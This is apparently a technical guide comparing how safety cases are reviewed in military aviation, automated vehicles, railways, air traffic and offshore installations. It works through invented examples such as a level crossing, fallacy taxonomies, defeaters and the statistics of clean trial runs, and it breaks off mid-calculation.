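Two years after the Plover enters service, a reviewer asks whether its use has departed from what the case describes. A good answer would be that 45 of last year's 300 flights went further north than the case allows, because the coastguard had asked for help. The duty holder would add that a named senior officer has approved these flights until the end of March, and that by then the squadron will either extend the case to cover the northern area or stop flying there. It would not be enough to reply that the squadron correctly authorised every flight, because an authorised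 flight can still fall outside the case.

The reviewer also asks which controls are weak. The duty holder names the forecast check before launch, which is the responsibility of the squadron's operations officer. Crews on six flights reported ice that the forecast had not predicted, all in the north, where there are few weather stations. Together, the two answers show that the squadron has moved into the area where its main protection against ice works worst. Someone who reviewed the context and the hazards separately might have missed this.

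By now changing the design would be very expensive. The duty holder can ban winter flights in the north, pay for better forecasts or ask for a modification. If the remaining risk is too high for the duty holder to accept, he or she has to refer it to someone more senior or stop the flights.

### Why airliners don't need a single case

Commercial aviation uses similar principles but divides the work. The aircraft manufacturer makes a safety argument about the design, the maintenance organisation makes one about maintenance, and the airline makes one about operations. Nobody has to own a single argument that covers all three.

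The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because all commercial flying takes place in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context. An airliner's designers know roughly how airlines will use it for the next 30 years. It will carry passengers between proper runways, and airlines will not start flying it at low level through valleys. Each organisation can therefore rely on the others' assumptions without much discussion.

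A military commander may do the equivalent of flying through the valley, and may have good reason to. The context differs between aircraft and can change within weeks, which may undermine assumptions in the design, maintenance and training at once. If three organisations each owned a separate argument, all three arguments could remain correct for the old use while nobody examined the new use. The Plover's manufacturer never claimed that its aircraft could fly in ice, nor did the forecasters claim to cover the northern sea.

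The division is a little less sharp than this suggests, because a military safety case still depends on evidence from organisations the duty holder doesn't control, such as manufacturers, maintenance companies and airfields. The article makes the duty holder responsible for telling the head of each organisation what the case needs from them, and each head should report any shortfall that might affect the case.

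### What the questions catch and what they cost

Questioning the owner about the Plover revealed a requirement that the project had traded away, test data from the wrong climate, and a gradual change in how the squadron used the aircraft. A reviewer who checked only the contents of the safety case would probably have been satisfied, because it had an analysis of icing, a rule about forecasts and a signed authorisation for every flight. Little of what the questioning revealed would have appeared in the document unless the owner had chosen to include it.

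A good nuclear inspector would find some of the same problems, because ONR also wants a case to match current operations and expects inspectors to check in person. The main differences under the military framework are that reviewers ask earlier and question someone who is accountable for the result. If the owner can't name the weak controls without calling a consultant, the reviewer learns something important about how people use the case.

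A project that starts its safety case early has to build much of the argument before it knows which aircraft it will get, and some of that work will turn out to be useless. The team may also be tempted to share out evidence collection too soon. The Military Aviation Authority warns that the people in charge of each line of development will then offer whatever documents they already have, and the result is the "apologetic" kind of safety case that Kelly described.

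The framework also takes up senior people's time. The duty holder must chair a formal review of the case at least once every 12 months, with all eight lines of development represented. RA 1205 lists a dozen other reasons to review it, including an accident, a design change, a change to the planned retirement date and a new duty holder.

Open questions also need a capable reviewer, because an owner who speaks well may do better than an honest one who explains things badly. The MAA publishes the questions partly to help authors build the argument, so owners can prepare polished answers. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the records behind an answer, such as the minutes of the May meeting or the log of northern flights.

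Independence is probably the weakest point once the aircraft is in service. The Military Aviation Authority requires independent assurance beforehand, but afterwards the duty holder owns the case, chairs the yearly review and signs the safety statement. Outside auditors may still examine the evidence when they audit the safety management system. If the context changes, the duty holder must "strongly consider" another independent review of the case. But the duty holder also decides whether the context has changed, and could conclude that 45 flights to the north were only a minor variation.

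## Guidance for automated vehicles, railways, air traffic and offshore installations

A European railway company has much the same freedom as a military duty holder to decide whether a change needs independent review, whereas in air traffic control the regulator decides which changes to review. Guidance also varies in its level of detail. The standard for automated vehicles gives assessors long lists of specific topics to look for, while Britain's offshore regulator works from 36 fairly broad principles.

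### Automated vehicles

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, from March 2023, added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). That is the latest edition listed in GlobalSpec, a database of engineering standards.

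Each requirement in UL 4600 comes with "prompt elements", topics that the safety case should address. Each prompt has one of four grades, which determines how easily a developer can leave the topic out. The questions in the last column are suggestions.

| Grade | What the developer must do | What an assessor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address it | Where is the evidence? |
| Required | Address it, unless it is inherently incompatible with the product | Is the topic really impossible for this product, or only inconvenient? |
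| Highly recommended | Address it or give a reason for leaving it out | Would the reason convince someone who didn't have to pay for the work? |
| Recommended | Nothing, since it is optional | Did the developer consider it? |

The standard contains criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the design process to the developer. For example, a developer must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find the hazards, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The standard's scope clause, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Developers should add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its driving conditions.

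A developer may also leave out topics that don't apply. Suppose a university buys a driverless shuttle, and the developer marks a prompt about driving in the dark as inapplicable because the shuttle runs only by day. The assessor could check the timetable and find that the last trip leaves at 4.30 p.m., which is after sunset in December. Even with an earlier last trip, a breakdown could leave the shuttle on the road at dusk. The developer then needs either evidence about night driving or a reliable way to get the shuttle off the road before dark. Marking a topic as inapplicable is a claim the assessor can check, and it usually creates a limit on use that somebody has to enforce.

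UL 4600 also names pitfalls alongside its prompts. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led much of the drafting, described many traps of this kind with Aaron Kane and Jen Black in a 2019 paper, *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. Three of them show how specific such a list can be:

- **The human filter.** A developer uses data from cars with human drivers to work out what its system will face on the road. But people avoid some dangerous situations without thinking about it, so those situations are missing from the data. An assessor can ask what the system does when it gets into one.
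- **Discounted failures.** A team explains away each failure as a fluke and goes on describing the system as one that has never failed. An assessor can ask for every failure in the test records, including those the team decided not to count.
- **Implicit controllability.** Conventional vehicle design relies on the driver to cope with a burst tyre or fading brakes. Once the driver has gone, the automated system has to cope, and an assessor can check whether anyone gave it that job.

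Haddon-Cave's warning about "self-fulfilling prophecies" covers discounted failures, but it is so general that a reviewer who knows only that warning still has to work out where to look. More specific warnings apply more narrowly, and the human filter is no use to someone reviewing an oil platform.

The standard's rules on who assesses the case are weaker than its prompts. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor to the standard last updated in September 2021, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. People inside the development team do the substantive technical assessment.

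The developer's engineers may be the only people who understand the system well enough to judge the technical claims, and having them do so also keeps trade secrets inside the company. But they are also the most likely to already believe that the system is safe. The independent auditor would notice a claim with no evidence behind it, but might well accept a false one with a tidy reference, such as the Nimrod safety case's claim that the bay had a fire suppression system. UL says the standard's second edition, published in March 2022, revised external and independent assessment, so the current rules may differ in detail.

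Outsiders can't easily make up for a weak assessment, because the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case or show it to any third party. The assessment report covers only how far the case conforms to the standard.

### Railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the common safety method, a legal procedure for European railways. The regulation never uses the term "safety case", but it requires much the same thing from a company making a significant change. The company must define the system, identify the hazards, show that each risk is acceptable and prove that the safety measures are in place. An independent "assessment body" then reviews both the process and the results.

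The company first decides for itself whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible outcome, how new and complicated the change is, and whether staff could monitor it and reverse it. It also has to take into account recent smaller changes to the same system. If it decides the change isn't significant, it only has to record its reasons.

Guidance published in December 2024 by ORR (the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator) says the assessment body doesn't review a company's decision about whether a change is significant. A company that wrongly calls a change insignificant can therefore avoid independent assessment, unless ORR later inspects its records. ORR suggests judging a new change together with recent smaller ones, which makes it harder to escape review by splitting up a large project.

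The company also chooses its assessor, which can be an outside firm or a group of its own staff. If the assessor is in-house, ORR looks for people who have different line managers, took no part in developing the safety measures and are free from undue commercial influence. It recommends involving the assessor from the start of the project, as long as this doesn't compromise the assessor's independence.

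The company may disagree with the assessor's findings if it documents its reasons. It then declares in writing that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level. If the change needs official authorisation, the regulator must accept the declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. In British nuclear regulation, by contrast, the dutyholder has to convince the inspector.

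Assessors must accept another assessor's existing report if the system will operate under the same conditions and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. The rule is meant to open up the rail market, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same signalling system safe again in every country. One shallow assessment could therefore lead several countries to accept an unsafe system. The EU no longer accepts British reports, though assessors within the UK must still accept each other's.

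*Recommendation for Use 01*, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) and the assessment bodies agreed in June 2019, reports that assessors disagreed about how deep their reviews should go. Some carried out detailed technical investigations, while others thought they only had to check that the company had gone through the steps. ERA wants detailed investigations. Assessors must have expertise in the technology, in risk assessment and in auditing management systems.

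The assessor should examine at least the most serious risks from end to end, much as ONR's inspectors do with a "deep thin slice". It chooses these risks without relying on the company's ranking, and needn't share its plan in detail with the company, which might otherwise put its effort into the areas it expects the assessor to examine. The assessor also checks that someone is responsible for every hazard in the log, and that nobody has passed a hazard to another organisation without that organisation's written agreement. ERA's *Recommendation For Use 02 for AsBos* (2023) later added a common template for the assessor's report.

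### Three ways to accept a railway risk

The company has three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and it may use different ones for different hazards. The assessor cannot require a particular way but must check that the company has applied its choice properly.

| Method | When the risk counts as acceptable | What the assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | A relevant code, widely recognised in the rail industry, covers the hazard | The code fits this hazard and this use, the company followed it, and any departure is at least as safe |
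| Reference system | A similar system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still win approval today | Functions, connections and conditions are similar, and the service record is good |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets criteria based on law or national rules | The model covers every mode of operation, and small changes in the inputs don't change the safety requirements much |

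Suppose a company wants to fit its trains with new doors and finds a recognised standard on how hard a closing door may press on a trapped passenger. If the standard covers the hazard, the company needn't analyse that risk any further. This saves a lot of work, and most railway hazards are old enough that the industry knows how to control them. But the standard may assume that a guard looks along the platform before the train leaves. If the company plans to run these trains without guards, a coat could be caught in a door that fully meets the standard without anyone noticing.

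ORR also allows codes from other industries, such as aviation, if the company can justify them to the assessor. The company would have to show that the measures work in a railway setting.

Alternatively, the company could compare its doors with a similar design already in service. The assessor needs to know how many of the older doors are in use, how many hours a day they run and how often they have failed dangerously. ORR warns that a good service record alone is unlikely to prove that a high-integrity technical system is safe enough. For example, 1,000 door controllers that each run for 20 hours a day accumulate 7.3 million hours a year. They would have to run for roughly 410 years, or about three billion hours in total, without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in a billion hours.

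ORR therefore also looks for evidence that the older system's engineers followed sound principles, and expects the new system to meet the same safety requirements. If the old controller had two independent channels and the new one has only one, the old controller's record doesn't show that the new one is safe.

The once-in-a-billion figure is one of the regulation's two design targets for explicit risk estimation. It applies to electronic functions whose failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths. "Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is one failure in 10 million hours. About four years of failure-free service from the 1,000 controllers could demonstrate that.

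An assessor has to check that the company hasn't applied these targets to purely mechanical parts or to the whole railway, which they don't cover. For electronics, meeting the target isn't enough, because the company must also control faults in the design. A software error that unlocks the doors under some rare combination of signals would be present on every train. A spare computer running the same software would have the same error, and a calculation of hardware failure rates wouldn't include it.

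Companies may also screen out trivial risks early. ORR gives the examples of a paper cut and a meteorite impact, which is far too unlikely to plan for. It expects companies to exclude few hazards. They must justify each exclusion to the assessor and check that the excluded risks together stay below a defined proportion of the total risk.

Britain's version of these rules may soon change. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, publishes *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*. The committee responsible for the guide plans to review it towards the end of 2026, after an updated regulation is released.

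### Air traffic services

Air traffic controllers can't stop all flights while engineers install new equipment, so they often have to switch systems while planes are in the air. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, allows for this in its 2006 *Safety Case Development Manual*. The manual distinguishes a "unit" safety case, which covers the continuing service, from a "project" safety case, which covers a particular change.

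The argument for a project typically has four parts: that the specification is safe, that the finished system meets it, that the switch to the new system will be safe, and that people will keep monitoring the system's safety afterwards. The switch is easy to neglect because it may last only one night. A reviewer could ask what happens if new radar screens fail at 2 a.m. on the first night, and whether the controllers on duty could go straight back to the old ones.

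EU Regulation 2017/373, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, governs changes like this. The service provider notifies the regulator, which decides whether to review the argument. The regulator must review it if the possible consequences, combined with the chance that the argument will be complex or unfamiliar to the provider, are significant. When the regulator reviews a change, the provider can't bring it into service until the regulator approves the argument.

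This is a sensible test, because people are more likely to make mistakes in an argument they have never made before. A provider replacing its tenth identical radio has already made nearly the same argument nine times, while one moving its controllers from a tower to a room full of cameras 100 miles away needs a new argument, even if it expects the new system to be very reliable. However, the regulator still depends partly on the provider's description of the change, and a provider could make an unusual project sound routine.

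Once UK inspectors have used the regulation to choose a case, they can use the Civil Aviation Authority's guide to change safety cases to assess its argument. A railway assessor, by contrast, sees only the changes that a company has called significant.

### Offshore installations in the UK

An oil or gas installation in British waters can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, assesses safety cases with a government body responsible for the offshore environment. The March 2006 edition of HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* sets out 36 principles describing what assessors look for. HSE still lists the principles among its current guidance.

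Most of the principles are broad. For example, the dutyholder should use a systematic process to identify all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards. The explanations under the principles are more specific, and several describe ways a case can understate a risk.

One such warning is about splitting a risk into parts that each look small enough to ignore. Suppose an author divides gas leaks into 40 types, each with a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a major accident, and dismisses all of them as trivial. Together they have about a one in 2,500 chance per year of causing one. An assessor can find this by adding up the risks the author dismissed.

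For offshore platforms where nobody normally works, HSE prefers to use the risk per occupied year. A maintenance worker who spends only 20 days a year on board might face a one in 20,000 annual risk of death there. That looks low, even though the platform is dangerous, because the worker is rarely on it. Somebody who worked there all year at the same hourly risk would face about a one in 1,100 risk, just under the one in 1,000 a year that the offshore industry typically treats as the most it can tolerate.

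Like ONR, HSE warns about calculations that justify doing nothing. If engineering judgement or good practice supports a safety measure but the calculation doesn't, the dutyholder must give the assessor a detailed explanation. HSE put the value of preventing a death at £1 million and, for offshore cost-benefit analysis, considered six times that the minimum threshold for a "grossly disproportionate" cost, partly because one accident can kill many people. A £4 million measure expected to save one life over the installation's lifetime would therefore be worth installing, even though its cost is four times its benefit.

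A figure like this lets a reviewer reject a bad calculation quickly, but authors may treat it as a pass mark. HSE says there is no simple cut-off and that very novel designs may need a higher factor.

The principles also require the safety case document itself to contain the main arguments and enough detail to make them convincing. It may refer to other documents only for additional support. ONR is less strict about this, but HSE's rule makes the assessor's job easier, which matters because there are at most 180 days to reach a decision.

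HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) divides the assessment into ten steps. An assessment manager reads the submission during the first 15 days and can return it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then assess their own topics and raise formal issues for the dutyholder to answer. The assessment manager combines their findings into a recommendation, and a separate decision maker decides by day 180 for a production installation, or by day 90 for other submissions. Separate procedures cover finely balanced decisions and disagreements between professionals, so a specialist's doubts don't have to be settled by compromise.

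Specialists must keep to the topics the assessment manager gives them, and they needn't reassess information that HSE has already accepted. This saves time, but an old argument could go unexamined while the platform corrodes. Dutyholders must therefore thoroughly review their own cases from time to time. HSE's *Thorough review inspection guide* gives inspectors criteria for judging whether dutyholders do this satisfactorily.

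Specialists also have templates and guides for 16 topics, from diving to human factors, listed in HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*. HSE gives these to dutyholders too. On its *Safety Cases* page, HSE asks dutyholders to complete at least the template for the initial review and strongly encourages them to complete the others. In HSE's experience, this speeds up assessment and improves the quality of submissions.

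### Australia's limits on reviewers

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), sets out how its assessors should review safety cases in its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025). Assessors always check certain legal requirements in detail, such as whether the workforce helped to develop the case. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, they normally also choose three or more topics to examine closely. At least two of these should be specific types of major accident where possible.

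NOPSEMA generally allows assessors only two requests for further written information on a new case, and one on a revision. If the case still isn't good enough, they should normally reject it. They should also avoid accepting a case with conditions, which requires the chief executive's agreement. If they propose to reject a case, the operator normally gets up to 180 days to change and resubmit it.

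These limits prevent a common problem in which an assessor who keeps asking for missing evidence ends up helping to write the case and, after many exchanges, may find it awkward to reject it. ONR's system of ratings and agreed improvements is more flexible, but NOPSEMA's approach gives operators a stronger reason to finish the case before submitting it.

NOPSEMA's assessors also generally assume that the operator's information is correct, which would have been a bad assumption about the Nimrod case. The policy allows assessors to use other relevant information, and earlier inspections and investigations help them choose topics. An assessor who knows that inspectors found seized valves last year can closely examine any argument that relies on those valves. But if nobody has inspected the equipment yet, a false description of it could easily pass.

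### Comparing the designs

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each system works.

| Guidance | How prescriptive it is | Pitfalls in the text | Who reviews | Risk that authors write to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Many detailed prompts, but no set design process | Yes, by name | An independent assessor, who may be an employee; the development team assesses the technical content | High, because the assessor mainly audits completeness |
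| European railways | Fixed legal steps, with three ways to accept a risk | None by name | An assessor the company chooses | Moderate, because the assessor can keep its plan private |
| Air traffic regulation | Fixed scope for the argument, free choice of method | None by name | The regulator, for the changes it selects | Moderate, because a provider can make a change sound routine |
| UK offshore | Broad principles, with detailed templates by topic | Warnings in the explanations | The regulator's specialists | High where authors fill in the templates |
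| NOPSEMA | Legal criteria, with topics the regulator chooses | None | The regulator | Moderate, because assessors mostly work from the operator's text |

Writing to the list can improve safety. If a dutyholder filling in HSE's human factors template realises that nobody has checked whether one person can close a heavy valve in time, and runs a trial, filling in the template has made the platform safer. If the dutyholder just adds a paragraph saying that the task is "considered achievable", the gap becomes harder to see. Which of these happens may depend largely on what the entry requires. It is harder to satisfy a request for the results of a timed trial with words alone than a request to "address operator workload".

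Broad criteria, such as ONR's nine qualities, are harder to copy into a safety case as headings, and the military framework's questions can lead an owner to issues that no template covers. But both need an experienced reviewer. A newcomer can use UL 4600 productively right away, at least for the hazards it covers. That makes detailed lists attractive to an industry with few people qualified to review its safety cases.

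ERA's approach seems the best protection against authors who write only to satisfy a checklist. The criteria are public, so companies know what a good case involves, but they don't know which risks the assessor will trace from end to end, so it is risky to prepare only the parts they expect to be checked. The approach works only if the sample is large enough and the assessor is willing to report bad news to the company that pays the fee. NOPSEMA and HSE don't have that conflict of interest, since the operator can't choose its regulator.

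Secrecy doesn't help with hazards missing from the hazard log, because an assessor who samples from the log can only pick what is in it. ERA therefore asks assessors to pay particular attention to how the company searched for hazards. An assessor might find that the company designing the new train doors did all its hazard identification in one afternoon, with nobody present who had ever worked on a platform.

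## Testing the argument and weighing the evidence

An assessor who traces a railway risk from end to end must still decide whether the reasoning is sound at each step. Guidance for regulated industries asks for this judgement but seldom explains how to make it. Spriggs (2020) noted that the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, had held many events on how to present assurance but none on how to receive it. Yuan and Kelly similarly complain that the notations for drawing safety arguments give little help to people who want to challenge those arguments.

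Tim Kelly published a step-by-step method for reviewing arguments in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes a review process based on it. Adelard, a safety consultancy, published a short guide called "Review and Challenge" in 2020. A reviewer first finds the argument, then checks its structure, tests whether each step follows, and finally tests the evidence. Testing the evidence last saves effort, because even excellent test results can't support a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

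An invented example will help. A railway company wants to install automatic barriers at a level crossing, on a line where 40 trains a day run at up to 100 mph. Its safety case, much shortened, makes these statements:

1. The barriers will be fully down before any train reaches the crossing.
2. A sensor 1,000 metres up the line detects approaching trains and misses fewer than one in 10,000.
3. The barriers are fully down within 20 seconds of detection.
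4. In a trial, the sensor detected 3,000 trains out of 3,000. The barriers passed their factory tests.

### Finding the argument and checking its structure

The reviewer first writes out the argument as a list of claims, with the evidence under each one. A claim has to be a sentence that could be true or false, so a heading such as "Detection system" doesn't count. If the safety case is several hundred pages of prose, making the list can take days, and the reviewer may have to guess what the author meant. Asking the author to confirm the list first helps the reviewer avoid criticising an argument the author didn't make.

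The next checks require little knowledge of railways. An argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) may not contain loops, because a claim in a loop ends up supporting itself. The reviewer also looks for branches that stop before they reach any evidence. The same working group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) allows an assertion without evidence only if practitioners in the field would find it self-evident.

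Safety arguments normally have unfinished branches early in a project. The working group calls an argument "valid" if its reasoning works, but the case isn't "sound" until evidence supports its claims. A reviewer can approve the reasoning before the test results exist. The tests may then become a formality, so the working group wants them to be broad enough to reveal evidence against the claim.

Software can help with some of this. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for ways to automate part of the review because manual review needs expensive expertise. A very simple program can find a circular argument, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of railways to recognise how autumn leaves affect a track sensor.

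### Testing whether each step follows

The reviewer now assumes that the lower claims are true and tries to describe a situation in which the higher claim is still false. A train at 100 mph covers 1,000 metres in 22.4 seconds, so the barriers would be down with 2.4 seconds to spare. A train at 125 mph would take only 17.9 seconds and would arrive while the barriers were still moving. The argument works only if no train goes faster than about 112 mph, and the safety case doesn't include that condition.

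Adding the missing statement strengthens a weak step. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the safety researchers who developed the Assurance 2.0 method, encourage authors to do this wherever they can, so that the conclusion has to be true if the claims below it are. The remaining doubt is then about a statement that somebody can check, such as the speed limit on the line. The added statement also shows anyone who later wants to run faster trains that the crossing's safety depends on the old limit.

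The same test exposes a worse problem. Statement 1 covers "any train", but statement 2 allows the sensor to miss one in 10,000. With 40 trains a day, the sensor could miss one every 250 days on average, and the barriers would be up when it arrived. If the company responds by adding a second sensor, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same train once in 100 million trains, or about once in 6,800 years.

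A reviewer who finds a weakness needs to identify which part of the argument it affects. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people easily challenge evidence when they should challenge how it is used. The factory tests of the barriers may be sound. But if the factory was heated and the crossing is not, the fault lies in the inference from the tests to the claim, so repeating the tests in the same factory wouldn't help.

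### Eight kinds of fallacy

Looking for exceptions takes imagination, which a list of common errors can prompt. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies in eight groups, for engineers without training in logic. The group names and descriptions in this table come from that paper, and the examples come from the invented crossing.

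| Group | Fallacies in it | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The argument uses its own claim as a premise | "The sensor is dependable because it is a high-dependability type" |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material hides weak support | Six pages on the barriers' paint, then one line on detection |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author cites an irrelevant authority or comparison | "Eleven other railways use this sensor", all of them in deserts |
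| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author misuses statistics or probability | A summer trial stands in for the whole year |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | A claim has no evidence | "There are no other credible hazards" |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | Something holds in some circumstances, and the author generalises | One lorry got clear in a demonstration, so no vehicle can be trapped |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The argument lacks something it needs | The sensor and barriers each passed, but nobody tested them together |
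| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Vague or ambiguous words mislead the reader | "The barriers close promptly" |

The groups of fallacies correspond to kinds of argument, so a reviewer who comes across a page of statistics can turn to the mathematical group without knowing all 33 entries or suspecting an error. Greenwell and colleagues had tried an existing classification by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, but found that a reader had to know which fallacy an author had committed before looking it up.

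Some entries also explain when the reasoning is acceptable. For example, the fact that nobody has found any other hazards is reasonable evidence that there are none if the company can describe a thorough search, but citing it is a fallacy if nobody has looked. The reviewer's job is therefore to examine the search.

Greenwell and colleagues started from five general catalogues of fallacies and removed those they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case. They left out deliberate deception, assuming that safety arguments don't contain it. That assumption looks optimistic given Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE deliberately withheld the scale of the Nimrod's hazards. They also left out wishful thinking because authors very rarely write it down, although it may well explain many of the fallacies that do appear.

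### How far two readers agreed

Greenwell and colleagues based the taxonomy on an earlier study, for which they found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a person without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of them read these independently, marked faulty reasoning and then met to agree on which marks were justified. They judged only the reasoning, so the results don't show whether any of the systems was unsafe.

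The first argument was for letting aircraft in Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was a proposal for a single safety argument covering all European airspace. The third was for storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss clay formation that, according to the safety case, should remain stable enough for ten million years. The last column of the table is derived from the other figures.

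| Safety case | Pages examined | Reader A | Reader B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Many of the faults were obvious once someone had pointed them out. In the vertical separation case, four statements supported a claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them were only statements that parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the training would work. Both readers spotted that the airspace case based its claim that the whole airspace was safe on the safety of each region, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region.

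Of the 45 faults the two readers eventually accepted, both had found only eight. Part of this mismatch arose because the vertical separation case repeated one bad inference 15 times, and reader A stopped marking it after the first few. But if the repeated inference counts as a single fault, both readers found only five of 31, or about one in six. Each reader also found two ambiguous passages in that case, and none of them matched.

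When two readers find different faults, there are probably more to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged fish appear in a second, and the same method can estimate the number of faults in a safety case. In the airspace case, one reader found 10 faults and the other found 8, with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or about 20 faults. The readers found 14 between them, so they may have missed six. The estimate is rough because the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to spot, but it still suggests that one competent reader isn't enough for an important case.

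Two readers and three cases can't establish how common fallacies are in general, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The study also couldn't show that the taxonomy helps anyone, because its authors built it afterwards. They planned controlled trials in which some reviewers would use the taxonomy and others would not.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A reviewer who marks a passage as "weak" hasn't given the author much to work with. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt something in the argument, and it can attack a claim, a step or a piece of evidence:

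- **A claim:** on a cold morning last November, a train reached the crossing while the barriers were still moving.
- **A step:** the two sensors are the same model and depend on the same rails, so they may miss the same trains.
- **A piece of evidence:** the trial log counted a train as detected even if the sensor registered it late.

The second of these would remove most of the benefit of the extra sensor, because the figure of 6,800 years depends on the two sensors failing independently. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar et al., 2025) has since classified such defeaters, giving reviewers another list to use.

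In GSN, a reviewer can draw a challenge as a dashed arrow pointing at any box or link. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over the target. The author can challenge the objection in the same way, perhaps with records showing that the November train set off from a siding just short of the crossing. The diagram then keeps both the objection and the answer for later reviewers who have the same worry.

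Assurance 2.0 makes this back-and-forth a central part of judging a case. The reviewer first checks that the argument works logically and that the evidence is strong enough, then looks for defeaters. If a defeater turns out to be wrong, it stays in the record with the reason. If it is right, the company has to change the crossing or the argument. If nobody can settle it, it becomes a residual doubt, and someone has to assess the risk and decide whether to accept it.

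The standard to aim for is "indefeasibility", which *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) borrows from the theory of knowledge. Nobody can know for certain that a system is safe, so Rushby asks for a justified belief that it is, reached after addressing every doubt and objection. In practice, no credible doubt should remain that could change the decision.

This criterion depends heavily on what people find credible. People who have never seen a sensor fail because of leaves may not think of leaves, or may dismiss them. A team can therefore judge its own argument indefeasible simply because it has run out of ideas. The criterion works better as a rule that reviewers may not stop while someone has a plausible objection that nobody has answered.

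Residual doubts add up, as small offshore risks do. Suppose a safety case leaves 50 doubts, each with a 1% chance of being a real problem. If they are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is a real problem.

In *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision* (2024), Bloomfield asks reviewers advising on a decision how confident they are in the claim and what that means for the decision. By the end, they should be able to point to a clear thread of reasoning, the doubts they explored, the evidence that could have disproved the claim, and what they did about any fallacies. A reviewer who has read only the summary report would struggle with all of these.

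### What a run of clean trials can prove

The last step is to test the evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants evidence to be relevant and trustworthy. It is relevant if the conditions under which it was produced match those in the claim, or if the author can justify the differences. It is trustworthy if competent people produced it and others can trace and check it.

The company's trial of 3,000 trains, all detected, sounds impressive. To see what it proves, suppose the sensor misses a fraction p of trains and each train is an independent trial. The chance of detecting n trains in a row is then:

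(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual approach is to ask how bad the sensor could be before such a run became very unlikely, meaning a chance of 5% or less. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly:

p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the sensor misses no more than one train in 1,000. Its claim of one in 10,000 is ten times stronger, and supporting it would take 29,956 clean trials. At 40 trains a day, that is just over two years of testing, but the trial lasted only 75 days. The same rule gives the three billion hours that the train door controllers needed.

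A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trains, so the company has a strong reason not to count one.

A good sensor can also fail the trial. If its true rate is one miss in 30,000 trains, three times better than the company needs, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trains without a miss. A failed trial therefore doesn't prove that the sensor is unfit, and testing alone is a slow and expensive way to find out whether a reliable system is good enough.

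Clean trials are weaker evidence about the future than people tend to assume. Someone who initially considers every possible miss rate equally likely, and then sees 30,000 clean trials, should expect only about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will be clean too. Likewise, two good years would imply only about a 50% chance of two more. To be more confident, the person needs other information, such as an understanding of how the sensor works.

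All of these figures also assume that the trials are independent, that the trial conditions match those in service, and that somebody notices every failure. The company ran its trial from July to mid-September, before the leaves fell. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the trial conditions were too easy for the results to count as evidence, running more trains in summer cannot justify more than 90% confidence.

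According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from Adelard's point of view, an earlier limit of one in 10,000 on such claims was based on what was practical to test. That limit did not allow for doubt about the assumptions. A reviewer can allow for that doubt by listing the assumptions beside the number and asking for evidence on each.

### Counting evidence once

A reviewer can weigh evidence other than failure counts, which is most of it, by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Even a long report gives a claim almost no support if its result would probably have turned up either way.

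Suppose the claim is that the sensor works on leaf-covered track, and the reviewer begins 80% sure of it. The supplier then sends a computer simulation in which the sensor works. The reviewer judges that the simulation would give this result 95% of the time if the claim were true, and 40% of the time if it were false, because the supplier chose the settings. By Bayes' rule, the new degree of belief is:

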